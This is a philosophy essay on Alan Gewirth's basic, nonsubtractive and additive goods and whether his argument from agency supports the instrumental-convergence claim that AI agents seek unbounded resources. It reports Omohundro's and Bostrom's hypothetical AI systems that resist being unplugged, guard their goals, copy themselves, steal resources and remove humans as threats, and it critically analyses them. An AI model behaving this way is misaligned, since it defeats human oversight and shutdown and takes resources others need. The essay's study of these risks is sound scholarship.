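# Basic, nonsubtractive and additive goods: do arguments from agency support unbounded resource acquisition?

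## Two arguments from agency and the question they raise

Basic, nonsubtractive and additive goods are three classes of things that every agent needs, whatever it is trying to do. An agent, in the broad sense, is a being or system that acts to achieve its purposes. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) distinguished the three classes as part of a theory of human rights. Basic goods, such as life, health and food, are those an agent needs to act at all. Nonsubtractive goods preserve its capacity to act successfully; for a person, these include safe working conditions and neighbours who do not steal or slander. Additive goods, such as education, income and wealth, increase that capacity.

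Gewirth's argument was about people. Thirty years after his main book, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence made a similar argument about machines. They hold that almost any sufficiently capable agent, whether it plays chess or calculates the decimals of pi, has reason to protect itself and to gather resources, in some versions without limit. Gewirth counts wealth among the additive goods, so his argument seems like it could support theirs.

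### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth joined the faculty of the University of Chicago in 1947 and published *Reason and Morality* in 1978. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he was writing against the prevailing philosophical views of his century. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer had treated moral statements as expressions of attitude, neither true nor false, and relativists later tied moral values to particular cultures. Gewirth set out to prove that there is a supreme moral principle that every rational agent must accept.

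According to Hume's Law, no "ought" follows from an "is". The fact that people need food, for example, does not by itself establish who ought to feed them. To avoid this obstacle, Gewirth starts from the standpoint of an agent who is already pursuing some purpose and works out what that agent is committed to thinking, rather than inferring that agents have a right to something from the fact that they need it. He calls a judgement "dialectically necessary" when an agent cannot reject it without contradicting the claim that it is an agent.

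The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most thorough defender, divides the argument into three stages. He notes in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that Gewirth does not make this division explicitly. Stage I starts with someone who acts for a purpose. She counts that purpose as good, in the thin sense of worth achieving (a burglar counts burglary as good in this sense). She cannot succeed in any purpose without freedom, which is control of her behaviour by her own unforced choice, and well-being, which covers the abilities and resources that action requires. So she must count freedom and well-being as necessary goods. In Stage II she reasons that, since she must have these goods, other people ought not to take them away, which amounts to claiming a right to them. In Stage III, her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent can cite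 the same ground, so she must grant them the rights she claims for herself. Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency: act in accord with the rights to freedom and well-being of those you affect as well as your own.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, reports that sceptics generally object to Stage II or Stage III because they doubt that an agent's need for something can oblige anyone else. Stage I has drawn less criticism, though Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, argues that it fails too. Stage I matters most for the question of resources, because an agent that gathers resources for its own ends needs a reason to value them but need not claim a right to them. Rights become relevant later, when one agent's acquisitions take away some of what another agent needs.

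### Instrumental convergence

The argument about machines goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of that paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so given its goal, it should resist anyone who tries to unplug it. For the same reason, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro told his audience that the argument does not depend on the goal ("I don't care what the goal is") or on whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. He expected such systems to improve themselves, to protect their goals from change, to protect themselves, and to acquire space, time, free energy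 and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If that is right, an observer who learns that a machine is very intelligent can infer little about what it ultimately wants. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that the machine's behavior is still somewhat predictable. Its first half is that an agent could obtain several things that would make it more likely to succeed, and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals" and in many different circumstances. Its second half, which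 Bostrom presents as an implication of the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

He lists five of them:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its final goals as they are, because its later self will work for them only if it still has them;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
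- technological perfection, because better techniques turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants;
- resource acquisition, because physical projects of nearly every kind use up matter and energy.

Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He remarks that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Similarly, Gewirth's agent may value her health as a means without craving it.

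Bostrom makes the claim about quantity in his conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds human reasoning ability, whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such a machine would have reason, in many situations, to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources", and to eliminate threats to itself if it could. Human beings may be threats, and they are made of usable matter. Bostrom repeated both the definition and this passage almost unchanged in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where they support the much larger conclusion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes the 2014 versions and disputes that conclusion.

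### How alike the two arguments are

Both arguments leave the agent's purpose unspecified. Gewirth does this because he wants a conclusion that binds everyone, and Bostrom because he expects not to know what goals a future machine will have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a later attempt to make Bostrom's thesis precise, defines a goal as convergent if most final goals make it instrumentally rational to pursue it, so the definition doesn't depend on knowing a particular agent's final goal.

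Both arguments move from an unspecified purpose to the means of achieving it. Some things help with nearly any purpose, so an agent has reason to want them even if we don't know what its purpose is. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Beyleveld (2013) describes Gewirth's necessary goods as "categorical instrumental needs", which are needs that an agent has as means whatever its ends are. Out of context, a reader could easily mistake that phrase for a definition of Bostrom's convergent values.

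The two lists overlap as well. Self-preservation corresponds to life, the most obvious of the basic goods. Cognitive enhancement corresponds to education, and resource acquisition to income and wealth, all of which are additive goods. Only goal-content integrity has no obvious counterpart. Gewirth's freedom comes closest, but it protects an agent's ability to choose and leaves open what the agent chooses. Someone who freely gives up one ambition for another loses nothing that Gewirth counts as a necessary good, but on Bostrom's account she gives up something she had instrumental reason to keep.

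### Where they part

Gewirth's "must" is a requirement of consistency. Stage I rests on the principle of instrumental reason that an agent ought to pursue whatever is necessary for its end or else give up the end. Beyleveld insists that this principle is prescriptive and would be false as a description of what agents always do. People neglect the necessary means to their ends every day, and Gewirth can call them inconsistent without their behaviour counting against his argument. Bostrom, by contrast, wants to work out what different kinds of system would do, so he sets aside whether their behaviour would count as prudentially rational or morally justifiable.

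Evidence therefore bears differently on the two arguments. A machine that made no effort to protect itself would be some evidence against Bostrom's prediction but none against Stage I. Even from a flawless proof of Stage I, one could not predict what a particular machine would do unless that machine also acts as consistency requires. Bostrom's own definition contains a similar gap, because a thing can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats usefulness and pursuit as separate claims, as Gallow does, and argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not show that agents would pursue such things on a catastrophic scale.

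The arguments also differ in how many agents they must cover. As Regan observes, Gewirth's argument must work for any particular agent if it is to work at all, so a single coherent agent with no reason to value some good is enough to remove that good from the list. Bostrom writes of "a wide range" of goals in his formal statement and "almost any" in the sentences around it, and either wording allows exceptions. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to die and who can do so at once. This agent has no reason to preserve itself, but Gallow grants that it does not count against a thesis about what is likely. A counterexample could therefore refute Stage I without refuting instrumental convergence.

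The two arguments also differ in what they count as an agent. For Omohundro, an intelligent system is anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Gewirth also requires an agent to control its behaviour by its own unforced choice, and Beyleveld adds that it must be able to ask what it may or ought to do. Some machines may fit only Omohundro's description, in which case Stage I does not apply to them. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, expect advanced AI to meet the stricter standard. They hold that the Principle of Generic Consistency is binding on "any human or AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They propose to base AI safety on it because, they argue, an agent's rationality can only increase, while its agreement with human values may fade.

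They can cite a version of the proof that runs on a computer. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) includes it as a case study. One of its lines is that the agent needs freedom and well-being "to achieve any purpose whatsoever", which is very close to where Omohundro and Bostrom begin. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot show that the premises are true of a given machine. Nearly the same idea about means leads Bostrom to a machine that takes whatever is within reach, and Kornai and colleagues to one with a duty to leave others what they need. The second conclusion depends on Stages II and III, which have no counterpart in Bostrom's argument.

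The last difference, and the important one for judging resource acquisition, is about amount. Gewirth names conditions of action. He defines additive goods, in a passage that *On the Normative Structure of Action* (1982) quotes, by their role in "increasing one's capabilities of action", and this definition sets neither a target nor a ceiling. It fits both an agent that learns one new skill and stops and one that never stops learning them. Beyleveld states the conclusion of Stage I as a requirement to *defend* one's possession of the generic conditions of agency, which are whatever an agent needs to act, or to act successfully, whatever its purposes. "Defend" fits keeping a capacity much better than increasing it. Bostrom's pi machine, by contrast, has reason to keep acquiring resources however many it already has.

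### The question

Does Gewirth's argument give an agent, whatever its goals, a reason only to keep its capacity to act, or also to enlarge that capacity without limit?

An agent might have reason to enlarge its capacity only as far as its purposes require. The claim that it has reason to acquire resources without bound is stronger than the claim that more would be useful, because it means that there is no amount at which the agent has reason to stop.

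If agency itself supported unbounded acquisition, an agent that stopped acquiring would be making a mistake whatever it wanted, and its designers could not change that by choosing different goals. If agency supports only keeping a capacity, the case for unbounded acquisition has to rest on something else, such as a goal that can never be finished or resources so easy to acquire that taking more sacrifices nothing. Pi has no last digit, so the pi example cannot show whether the machine keeps acquiring resources because it is an agent or because its task is endless. Bostrom argues separately that even agents with modest goals would keep expanding, but that argument relies on new resources becoming easier to acquire as technology matures.

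Suppose an AI system seeks a second data centre. The first question is what kind of good this is, since the same building might replace failing hardware or double the system's speed. The next is what an agent must accept about a good of that kind merely because it is an agent, and whether that conclusion holds for agents with very narrow or temporary purposes, for whom a second data centre would be useless. If some reason to want it remains, we must ask how much computing would be enough, and whether the system must grow merely to keep what it has, as it might if its rivals are growing. An agent could also value the data centre and still have reason not to pursue it, because pursuit has costs and risks, and other agents may have claims on the same land and electricity. These questions must be answered before we can judge from real AI systems' behaviour whether they are maintaining a capacity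 or expanding it.

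## Sorting goods: needed to act, to keep a capacity, or to enlarge it

Gewirth introduces the three kinds of good early in the second chapter of *Reason and Morality* (48–63). In *The Problem of Moral Justification*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that an agent need not consider her purpose good, even in Gewirth's thin sense, because a person can pursue a goal she despises or has no opinion about. If Piper is right, an agent may not have to value the things on Gewirth's list. We can still sort them, because Gewirth defines each kind by what an agent can do with or without the thing, and a person who despises her goal still needs food to pursue it.

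### The three definitions

All three kinds are generic conditions of agency. Beyleveld notes that the lack of such a condition need not do harm immediately, as long as the agent will become less able to achieve its purposes if the lack continues.

Basic goods are those needed to act at all. They include life, mental equilibrium (enough stability of mind to pursue what one wants), and the means to both, such as food, shelter and health. Food is basic because someone who goes without it for months cannot act at all, even though someone who misses lunch can still act well all afternoon.

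Nonsubtractive goods keep an agent's capacity from shrinking. Gewirth's examples mostly concern wrongs that other people might do to the agent, such as theft, lies, broken promises and slander. Each leaves the victim able to do less than before. This is obvious with theft but less so with a broken promise, because the victim may never have possessed what the other person promised. But suppose a plumber promises to come on Tuesday and the householder turns down two others. If he fails to appear, she is worse off than if he had promised nothing. So what an agent has, for this purpose, includes what it has good reason to rely on.

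Additive goods enlarge the capacity. Besides education, income and wealth, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-esteem and the virtues of prudence, temperance and courage. The virtues are listed because they are useful. People who plan ahead, control their appetites and face danger steadily tend to achieve more of whatever they set out to do. Self-esteem is also useful, since people who think little of their abilities often give up early.

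Beyleveld counts accurate information as a nonsubtractive good and access to new information as an additive one. For example, a walker with a faulty map gets lost on a route she could otherwise have finished, while a map of the next valley lets her take a walk she couldn't take before.

These are only illustrations. One could deny that courage belongs on the list without weakening Gewirth's argument, which relies on the abstract idea of a generic condition. The details have to be worked out in particular cases.

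Beyleveld's definitions of nonsubtractive goods are inconsistent in a small but important way. The 2011 article defines them as what an agent needs to maintain its ability to act, whereas *Williams' False Dilemma*, published two years later, says they maintain an agent's "general capacities for successful action". Under the earlier wording, food would be nonsubtractive, since people must eat to stay able to act, and the distinction between basic and nonsubtractive goods would disappear. The later wording preserves the distinction, because a shopkeeper whose takings are stolen can still act in many ways but will succeed less often. The 2011 article also favours this reading, since it adds that agents need nonsubtractive and additive goods to act successfully rather than to act at all.

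### Freedom as well as well-being

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the three levels only to well-being. Beyleveld reads Gewirth as applying them to freedom too, which makes six categories. Basic freedom includes freedom of thought and freedom to act on the purposes one has chosen. A driving licence can illustrate nonsubtractive and additive freedom. A driver who loses hers still acts by her own choice, but she has less control over where she goes and when. A learner who passes the test has more control than before.

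Some goods belong to both freedom and well-being. Deception, for example, reduces freedom because a deceived person does not make an informed choice, and well-being because she is likely to fail at what she is doing. Most resources belong to well-being, and the rest of the sorting focuses on them.

### Ranking by need

Gewirth ranks goods by how necessary they are for action, which he calls their degrees of needfulness for action. He uses this standard mainly to settle conflicts between people's rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child only by ruining her clothes. She has a duty to save the child because life matters more to successful action than undamaged property does. A single agent can also apply the standard to its own goods, for example by selling a piano to pay for medicine.

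Basic goods usually take priority over nonsubtractive goods, which in turn take priority over additive ones. But this ranking is only a guide to what people need most, and the encyclopedia's other main example is an exception. A state may tax wealthy people to give poor children a basic education. The taxpayers' existing property is nonsubtractive for them, and education is additive for the children. The additive good takes priority here because a child who never learns to read cannot pursue a great many purposes, while a rich person who pays somewhat more tax can still do almost everything she could do before.

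Two goods of the same kind can therefore rank far apart. Literacy and a tenth rental property are both additive, though literacy is much more necessary for action. An agent that keeps gathering resources will probably meet its more urgent needs early, so each further acquisition tends to rank lower than the last. But an agent with nothing more pressing to do may still have reason to want a low-ranked good.

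### A test in four questions

The definitions can serve as a test, which works best on a specific amount of a good, because an agent might need some money for every purpose it could have without needing a million pounds for every one.

1. Without this, could the agent act at all, either now or after a long time without it? If not, the good is basic.
2. If the agent already has it, would losing it leave the agent less able to succeed than it is now? If so, the good is nonsubtractive.
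3. If the agent does not have it, would gaining it leave the agent more able to succeed than it is now? If so, the good is additive.
4. Would it be useful whatever the agent's purpose was, or is it useful only for this one? If only for this one, it is an ordinary means to an end, and none of the three labels applies.

The last question is easy to forget, because an agent absorbed in one project will feel the loss of a specialised tool as keenly as the loss of its savings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a mountaineer, a doctoral student, a chess player and a tomato grower. Each needs some things that the others do not, but they all need certain general abilities to get far. An ice axe is vital to the mountaineer and no help to the chess player at the board, so it is not a generic good. But a chess player who owns an ice axe can sell it and spend the money on anything, so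 the axe is generic up to its resale price.

Regan shows that the question can be hard to answer even for freedom, because it is unclear whether the freedom to paint one's house blue is the same as the freedom to paint it orange. If the two are separate, a person who wants a blue house needs only the first, and neither is useful for every purpose. Gewirth and Beyleveld avoid this result by treating freedom as one general capacity to control one's behaviour, which serves any purpose. Regan rejects this view. He finds it somewhat plausible for the inner ability to choose, but not at all plausible for freedom from interference. He seems right about interference, since a town council could forbid orange houses and permit blue ones. Money and computing power come closer than freedom from interference to serving every purpose, because the same money could buy blue or orange paint. But if a purpose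 requires only one tin of paint, money for ninety-nine more does not help achieve it.

### One item, several kinds

Whether a good is basic, nonsubtractive or additive depends on the circumstances of the person who has it, and the most common mistake in sorting goods is to give each type a fixed label. Gewirth lists income and wealth as additive goods, but many particular sums of money are not additive. For a starving person with no other way to get food, £1,000 is basic, because without it she will soon be unable to act. For someone whose whole savings are £1,000, it is nonsubtractive, because she can act without it, but if she lost it, a broken boiler could force her to abandon her other plans. For a billionaire, another £1,000 is additive at most, and may not even be that if it doesn't let her do anything she couldn't do already.

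A single sum of money can also belong to more than one category. Gewirth argued that there is a human right to employment, partly because wages serve both basic and additive well-being. They pay for food and housing, and the rest can buy things that improve a person's life. The sensible way to sort a wage is to divide it, counting the part that pays for necessities as basic and the remainder as additive or nonsubtractive.

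Whether a good is basic depends on the agent's constitution as well as its circumstances. Beyleveld points out that air of a certain composition keeps humans alive but might do nothing for an agent with a different biology, and that peanuts are healthy for most people but life-threatening for those with an allergy. In his account, an agent has rights to such things only insofar as they are actually conditions of its agency. For a machine, electricity may be basic and air irrelevant.

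### The moving baseline

Another difficulty is that gaining a good changes its kind. Nonsubtractive and additive goods are both defined relative to the agent's current capacities, which change as it gains goods. Knowing Spanish is an additive good for someone who cannot yet speak it. Once she has learned it, it is nonsubtractive, because losing it to a head injury would leave her less able than she is.

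Let C(R) be an agent's ability to succeed with resources R, and let x be a further resource. Gaining x raises that ability by C(R + x) − C(R), and later losing x lowers it by the same amount if nothing else has changed. The two cases differ only in whether the agent starts from the lower level or the higher one.

The moving baseline gives an agent reason to protect the gains it has made, but does not require it to make any. Each gain becomes part of what the agent has reason to keep, so the level it tries to maintain rises, and it won't willingly let that level fall. This need to maintain a level can't explain why the agent reached it. Suppose one of two sisters inherits £20,000 and the other does not. The first now has more to protect. The second is as able as she was before, so she has no lost capacity to restore. If she has reason to want £20,000, it must come from what the money would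 add.

A very literal reading of "now" gives odd results. If a thief empties a shopkeeper's till on Monday and the police return the money on Tuesday, the money makes her more able than she was on Monday night, so its return would count as additive. Yet getting one's own money back clearly restores a capacity. Conversely, if someone borrows a friend's fast computer for a weekend, she is less able on Monday than she was on Sunday, but it would be strange to say that returning the computer damages a capacity she had reason to maintain.

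The phrase "general capacities" in *Williams' False Dilemma* suggests a way to handle both cases. A general capacity is one that lasts, so the baseline should be the level at which the agent normally operates, ignoring brief interruptions and windfalls. The definitions do not specify how long a change must last before it counts. Anyone who describes an acquisition as maintenance should therefore state what level the agent is maintaining and since when, because almost any expansion will look like repair if the baseline is a high enough past level.

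### A carpenter

Insulin is a basic good for a self-employed carpenter who has diabetes and depends on it, though for most people it is not a good at all. She could miss a dose and still work that morning, but she would die if she went without it for long.

Her van is a nonsubtractive good. Without it she could still act, and even do some carpentry, but she would be less able to do anything that involves carrying things or travelling. A customer owes her £3,000 and has promised to pay on Friday. That money is also nonsubtractive, although it is not yet in her account, because she has already planned around it.

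She is thinking of taking an evening course in bookkeeping. The course is additive because the skill would help with almost any project that involves money. Once she has the skill, she will have reason not to lose it. She also owns a jig for cutting dovetail joints, which fails the fourth question. If she gave up carpentry, the jig would be worth only the £60 she could sell it for.

Suppose an aunt leaves her £20,000. If she can already pay for her insulin and her other necessities, the whole sum is additive. But if her income has collapsed and she cannot otherwise pay for medicine, the first part of the legacy is basic, and only what remains after she has met her needs and kept her business going is additive.

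### A software agent with 64 processors

The purpose of a hypothetical program is to plan delivery routes for a supermarket chain. It normally runs on 64 identical processors and finishes each night's plan in three hours. It cannot run on fewer than eight, the minimum needed to hold its model in memory. For simplicity, its speed is proportional to the number of processors. The test concerns only what the program can do, so it does not matter whether the program controls its behaviour by its own unforced choice, as Gewirth requires of an agent.

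Eight processors are basic, as is the electricity to run them. No particular processor is basic, because the program could lose any one of the 64 and keep running, so the test has to specify an amount. The other 56 are nonsubtractive: if the program lost them it would still run, but a night's plan would take 24 hours. Another 64 would be additive, because they would cut the planning time to an hour and a half and speed up any other task the program might take on.

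| Processors | While the program has 64 | After it gains 64 more |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | Basic | Basic |
| Next 56 | Nonsubtractive | Nonsubtractive |
| Next 64 | Additive | Nonsubtractive |
| Any beyond 128 | Additive, if they add capacity | Additive, if they add capacity |

The basic amount stays at eight. The nonsubtractive amount grows from 56 to 120, but only because the program has already expanded. In the first column, keeping what it has gives the program no reason to expand. Calling a good "additive" also doesn't show that the program has a reason to acquire more of it. For example, if the lorries leave at six in the morning and the plan is ready by three, finishing it earlier may not improve any deliveries.

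The program's database of customers' addresses fails the fourth question. Losing the addresses would ruin the night's plan, but the same program would have no use for them if its purpose were to play chess.

A new acquisition can maintain a program's capacity without enlarging it. If four of its 64 processors fail during the year and the program obtains four identical ones, it returns to its normal level, so the new processors are nonsubtractive even though it has never had them before. If the replacements are twice as fast, they do the work of eight old ones, and the program ends up with the equivalent of 68. Half of the new capacity then maintains the old level and half enlarges it. Likewise, the part of a second data centre that makes up for failing hardware is nonsubtractive, and the rest is additive.

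## Working out what an agent must accept about each kind of good

A second data centre may be partly a nonsubtractive good and partly an additive good for the system that seeks it, but this classification doesn't show whether the system has a reason to want either part. In Stage I, Gewirth tries to show that every agent has a reason to value the generic conditions of its agency, whatever its purposes. The wording of his conclusion matters because having to defend what one has is very different from having to keep adding to it.

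### The derivation

Beyleveld conducts the argument in the first person, through a representative agent he calls Albert. The self-employed carpenter can take Albert's place. She is cutting a worktop (X) in order to finish a customer's kitchen (E), and she reasons as follows:

1. I am doing X, by my own choice, for purpose E.
2. I value E enough to do X for it.
3. If I need something in order to achieve E, I ought to get it or keep it, or else give up E.
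4. There are some things that I need whatever E is.
5. So I ought to defend my possession of those things, unless I am willing to accept general damage to my capacity to act.

Each step of the agent's argument must follow only from the idea that she acts for purposes. She can't use her character or preferences, such as generosity or a love of money, as premises, because another agent might not share them. She also doesn't need to settle whether she has free will, because Beyleveld counts behaviour as voluntary if the agent feels that she is its cause, even if it was determined long ago.

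Piper objected that a person can pursue a goal she despises. The second line allows for this, because "value" here means only a favourable attitude that is strong enough to make her act and that she does not feel compelled to have. A man who writes a spiteful review values hurting its target in this sense, even if he believes he ought not to.

The third line is the principle of instrumental reason, and the argument depends on it more than on the other lines. An agent can satisfy it by either taking the means or dropping the end, so it does not require the carpenter to finish the kitchen. Beyleveld claims that anyone who rejects it has misunderstood what acting is, since the point of acting is to achieve something. If the carpenter knows that she cannot cut the worktop without a saw, but sees no reason either to find one or to abandon the job, it is hard to say in what sense she is trying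 to finish the kitchen.

The fourth line is about what agents are like. Any agent with a body and limited powers needs some things for everything it does. Beyleveld adds in passing that these needs come in degrees, which becomes important for additive goods.

### A reason that is both categorical and instrumental

Beyleveld also puts the conclusion as the claim that the agent "categorically instrumentally" ought to defend these things. The carpenter's reason to look after her health is instrumental because she needs her health only as a means to whatever she is trying to do. Most instrumental reasons depend on a particular purpose. A cook who wants bean stew tomorrow ought to soak the beans tonight, but if she decides on omelettes instead, the reason disappears. The carpenter's reason is categorical because it remains when her purpose changes, since she will need her health as much for her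 next purpose as for this one.

The agent must accept the conclusion because denying it would be inconsistent with understanding herself as someone who acts for purposes. *Williams' False Dilemma* rejects the explanation that she must accept it because doing so will help her achieve those purposes. Her health is useful to her, but believing that she has a reason to defend it can be useless or even harmful, although the belief is correct. A hypochondriac might get more done if she never thought about her health, but she would still have a reason to protect it.

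It does not follow that agency is an end in itself. Kant held that we must always treat humanity, by which he meant a person's rational agency, as an end. Beyleveld, who follows Kant in much else, says that Stage I does not imply this. The difference matters for resources because, if agency were valuable in itself, an agent might have reason to enlarge its capacity even when it had no use for the extra. The carpenter values her capacity because of what she wants to do with it, so she has reason to increase it only if the increase could help her do something.

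### The exit

The "unless" clause makes the conclusion look much less demanding. Beyleveld writes that Albert does not contradict himself if he risks or even ends his agency, provided he understands and accepts what this will do to his ability to act. A hunger striker who knows that fasting may kill him is consistent, as is a monk who gives away his property or a boxer who accepts that his hands will never be quite as good again.

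An agent can suffer "generic damage" by giving up a little of its capacity to act or all of it. A note in *Williams’ False Dilemma* explains that Beyleveld chose this phrase because agents can act without some of the generic conditions. The wording "unless I am willing to stop being an agent" would not have covered the boxer, who goes on acting with weaker hands.

The clause still rules something out. If the carpenter gambles away the money for her insulin while fully intending to keep working as before, she has not defended a condition of her agency. She has not accepted its loss either, because her plans still depend on it.

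Looking back on the argument later, Beyleveld insists that an agent has to accept only that she ought to defend the generic conditions of her agency if she wishes to be an agent, or a successful one. She does not have to accept that she ought to defend them unconditionally. He adds that defenders of Gewirth do not assume that agents necessarily want to remain agents, or successful ones. The agent therefore decides how much capacity to keep, and Stage I sets no minimum, even for basic goods.

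### Basic and nonsubtractive goods

The carpenter will need insulin for whatever she wants to do next month, so she ought to guard her supply unless she is willing to lose everything that depends on it.

For basic goods, Beyleveld's "defend" is shorthand for getting them as well as keeping them. He writes that the agent ought to "defend" her possession of the generic conditions and do what she must to "retain" them. Taken literally, these verbs seem to leave out a starving man, who has no food to defend, and it would be absurd if Stage I gave him no reason to look for some. The principle of instrumental reason gives him one, because the version in *Williams’ False Dilemma* covers acting to "obtain or keep" whatever one needs for an end. Beyleveld also opens Stage II by moving from defending these conditions to having them whenever possible, on the ground that an agent who lacks them is less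 able to defend them.

The carpenter's van is a nonsubtractive good, and the verbs apply to it unchanged. Losing it would be general damage of the kind the conclusion mentions, so she ought to lock and insure it unless she is willing to be less able. If she retires and gives it to her niece, knowing what she will no longer be able to do, she is consistent because she has accepted being less able.

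We can extend "defend" to cover obtaining basic goods such as food because every purpose requires them, so the starving man must find food or give up all his ends. This reason does not apply to additive goods. The carpenter can finish the kitchen and pursue most of her other purposes without learning bookkeeping. She would need the course only if she wanted to do something that required it, such as run the accounts of a larger firm. Her reason to take it would then come from that ambition, which other agents need not share.

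### What an agent might owe to additive goods

The commitment to additive goods can mean at least three things, and only the last of them would support unbounded acquisition:

- Protecting the means of improvement. The carpenter ought not to let anyone take away her opportunities to become more able.
- Valuing improvement when it is available. She ought to count an increase in her ability as a point in favour of an option, and weigh it against the costs.
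- Always seeking more. She ought to keep increasing her ability, and there is no level at which she may stop.

Suppose the council plans to close a college that runs an evening course in bookkeeping. If an agent only has to protect the means of improvement, she has a reason to object to the closure, even if she hasn't enrolled this year. If she must also value improvement, she has some reason to take the course, though she may decide that the fee is too high or that she would rather spend her evenings with her children. If she must always seek more improvement, those reasons can only justify putting the course off, and after finishing it she has to find something else to learn.

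Protecting the means of improvement is the reading closest to Beyleveld's words. His 2011 article describes additive needs as what an agent needs "to be able to improve" its ability to act, and gives access to new information and opportunities to learn new skills as examples. An agent can possess and defend an opportunity before improving at all. The college is a good of this kind. If additive goods are opportunities, "defend my possession" no longer seems an awkward fit. Even this modest commitment assumes that the agent might have some use for improvement, which Regan's objections from narrow purposes put in doubt.

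The second reading requires more than the principle of instrumental reason as Beyleveld states it, because that principle covers only what an end requires. A course that would make the carpenter's projects a little more likely to succeed is helpful, but the projects do not require it. One way to support this reading is to use Beyleveld's remark that needs come in degrees. If she needs the skill slightly, perhaps she has a slight reason to acquire it. Another way is to add a principle that anyone who wants an end has some reason to take what makes it more likely. Beyleveld does not argue for this principle, but it is hard to reject. If someone knew that one of two equally easy roads was more likely to lead home but saw no reason to prefer it, they would hardly seem to be trying to get home.

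A further argument for valuing improvement could undermine the contrast between defending and acquiring. The carpenter ends up £500 worse off than she would have been whether a burglar takes £500 from her or she misses a chance to earn £500. Since she cares about money only for what she can do with it, she seems to have no reason to mind the loss more than the missed gain.

A partial answer is that people choose their purposes based on what they already have. She has promised customers work that depends on the stolen £500, but none of her plans depend on the money she failed to earn. Losses therefore tend to disrupt existing purposes more often than missed gains do. This is only a tendency, though, and where the £500 would make the same difference either way, it seems arbitrary to say that she has a reason to keep it but none to earn it. I think this is enough to show that an agent with ordinary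 purposes who values protecting the means of improvement should also value improvement itself.

The same comparison counts against a requirement to always seek more. The carpenter may give up £500 if recovering it would take too much trouble, so she may pass up a £500 gain for the same reason. The exit clause is a stronger reason, because if an agent can knowingly give up some or all of its capacity without contradicting itself, it can hardly contradict itself by declining to enlarge that capacity. Acquiring abilities and resources also takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its purposes. A route-planning program that spent every night bargaining for processors would have no time to plan routes.

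None of this makes endless acquisition inconsistent. According to *Williams' False Dilemma*, an agent may adopt any coherent policy until the argument establishes a commitment that conflicts with it. As far as Stage I goes, a miser and a hermit can both be consistent agents, and the miser is mistaken only if he thinks the hermit is contradicting herself.

### Why Gewirth calls additive goods necessary

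Gewirth counts education and income as necessary goods, which might suggest that he had something more demanding in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that every agent wants to succeed in her actions, since achieving her purposes is the point of acting. Without certain general abilities and conditions, success in any purpose is impossible "or at least unlikely", so every agent must regard these abilities and conditions as goods she cannot do without.

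Gewirth's reasoning covers additive goods because of the words "at least unlikely", but a kind of good can be necessary even when more of it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone who has never been to school succeeds in a tenth of what she attempts. Basic schooling would raise this to six tenths, a degree would raise it to two thirds, and a second degree would leave it there. The reasoning applies clearly to basic schooling, without which she will probably fail. It applies less clearly to the first degree, which makes already likely success somewhat more likely, and it gives her no reason to take the second.

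Wanting to succeed also differs from wanting to make success as likely as possible. The carpenter wants to finish the kitchen, but she would not spend her savings to raise her chance of finishing from 98 to 99 per cent, because she has other uses for the money. An agent that cared about nothing except the probability of finishing might spend everything it had. It would do so because it was single-minded, and other agents need not be.

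Gewirth's premise conflicts with Beyleveld's denial that agents necessarily want to go on being successful, unless "success" covers different things in each. While the carpenter is cutting the worktop in order to finish this kitchen, she must want to finish it. It doesn't follow that she wants to succeed in whatever she may attempt ten years from now. If she doesn't, she has much less reason to acquire general abilities, which are most useful to people who don't yet know what they will want.

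### Does the argument rest on prudence?

A recent disagreement among Gewirth's defenders centres on whether an agent must care about success in general. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, asks why a real person would care about what agents in general need. Someone who wants to climb the Matterhorn might care more about having a personal trainer.

Bauhn's answer is prudence, which he understands roughly as Aristotle did, as the ability to judge what makes for a good life as a whole. A prudent climber knows that she may have other purposes later and wants to be able to achieve those too. She therefore comes to think of herself as what Bauhn calls a "generic agent", one who wants to succeed as an agent and not only as a climber. She wants to protect her freedom for the rest of her life, keep what her past efforts have achieved, and be able to take up new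 projects. Bauhn also uses this idea to defend Gewirth's later step from an agent's own claims to the rights of others.

Beyleveld thinks talk of prudence has done Gewirth's argument great harm. He explains that Gewirth used "prudential" in two senses. It can mean that the agent's own needs justify a claim, or only that nobody has yet shown that she must treat other agents' commitments as her own. Readers who notice only the first sense take Gewirth to be deriving everything from self-interest. In Beyleveld's account, the agent must defend certain things because she must accept the principle of instrumental reason, and her needs determine which things those are.

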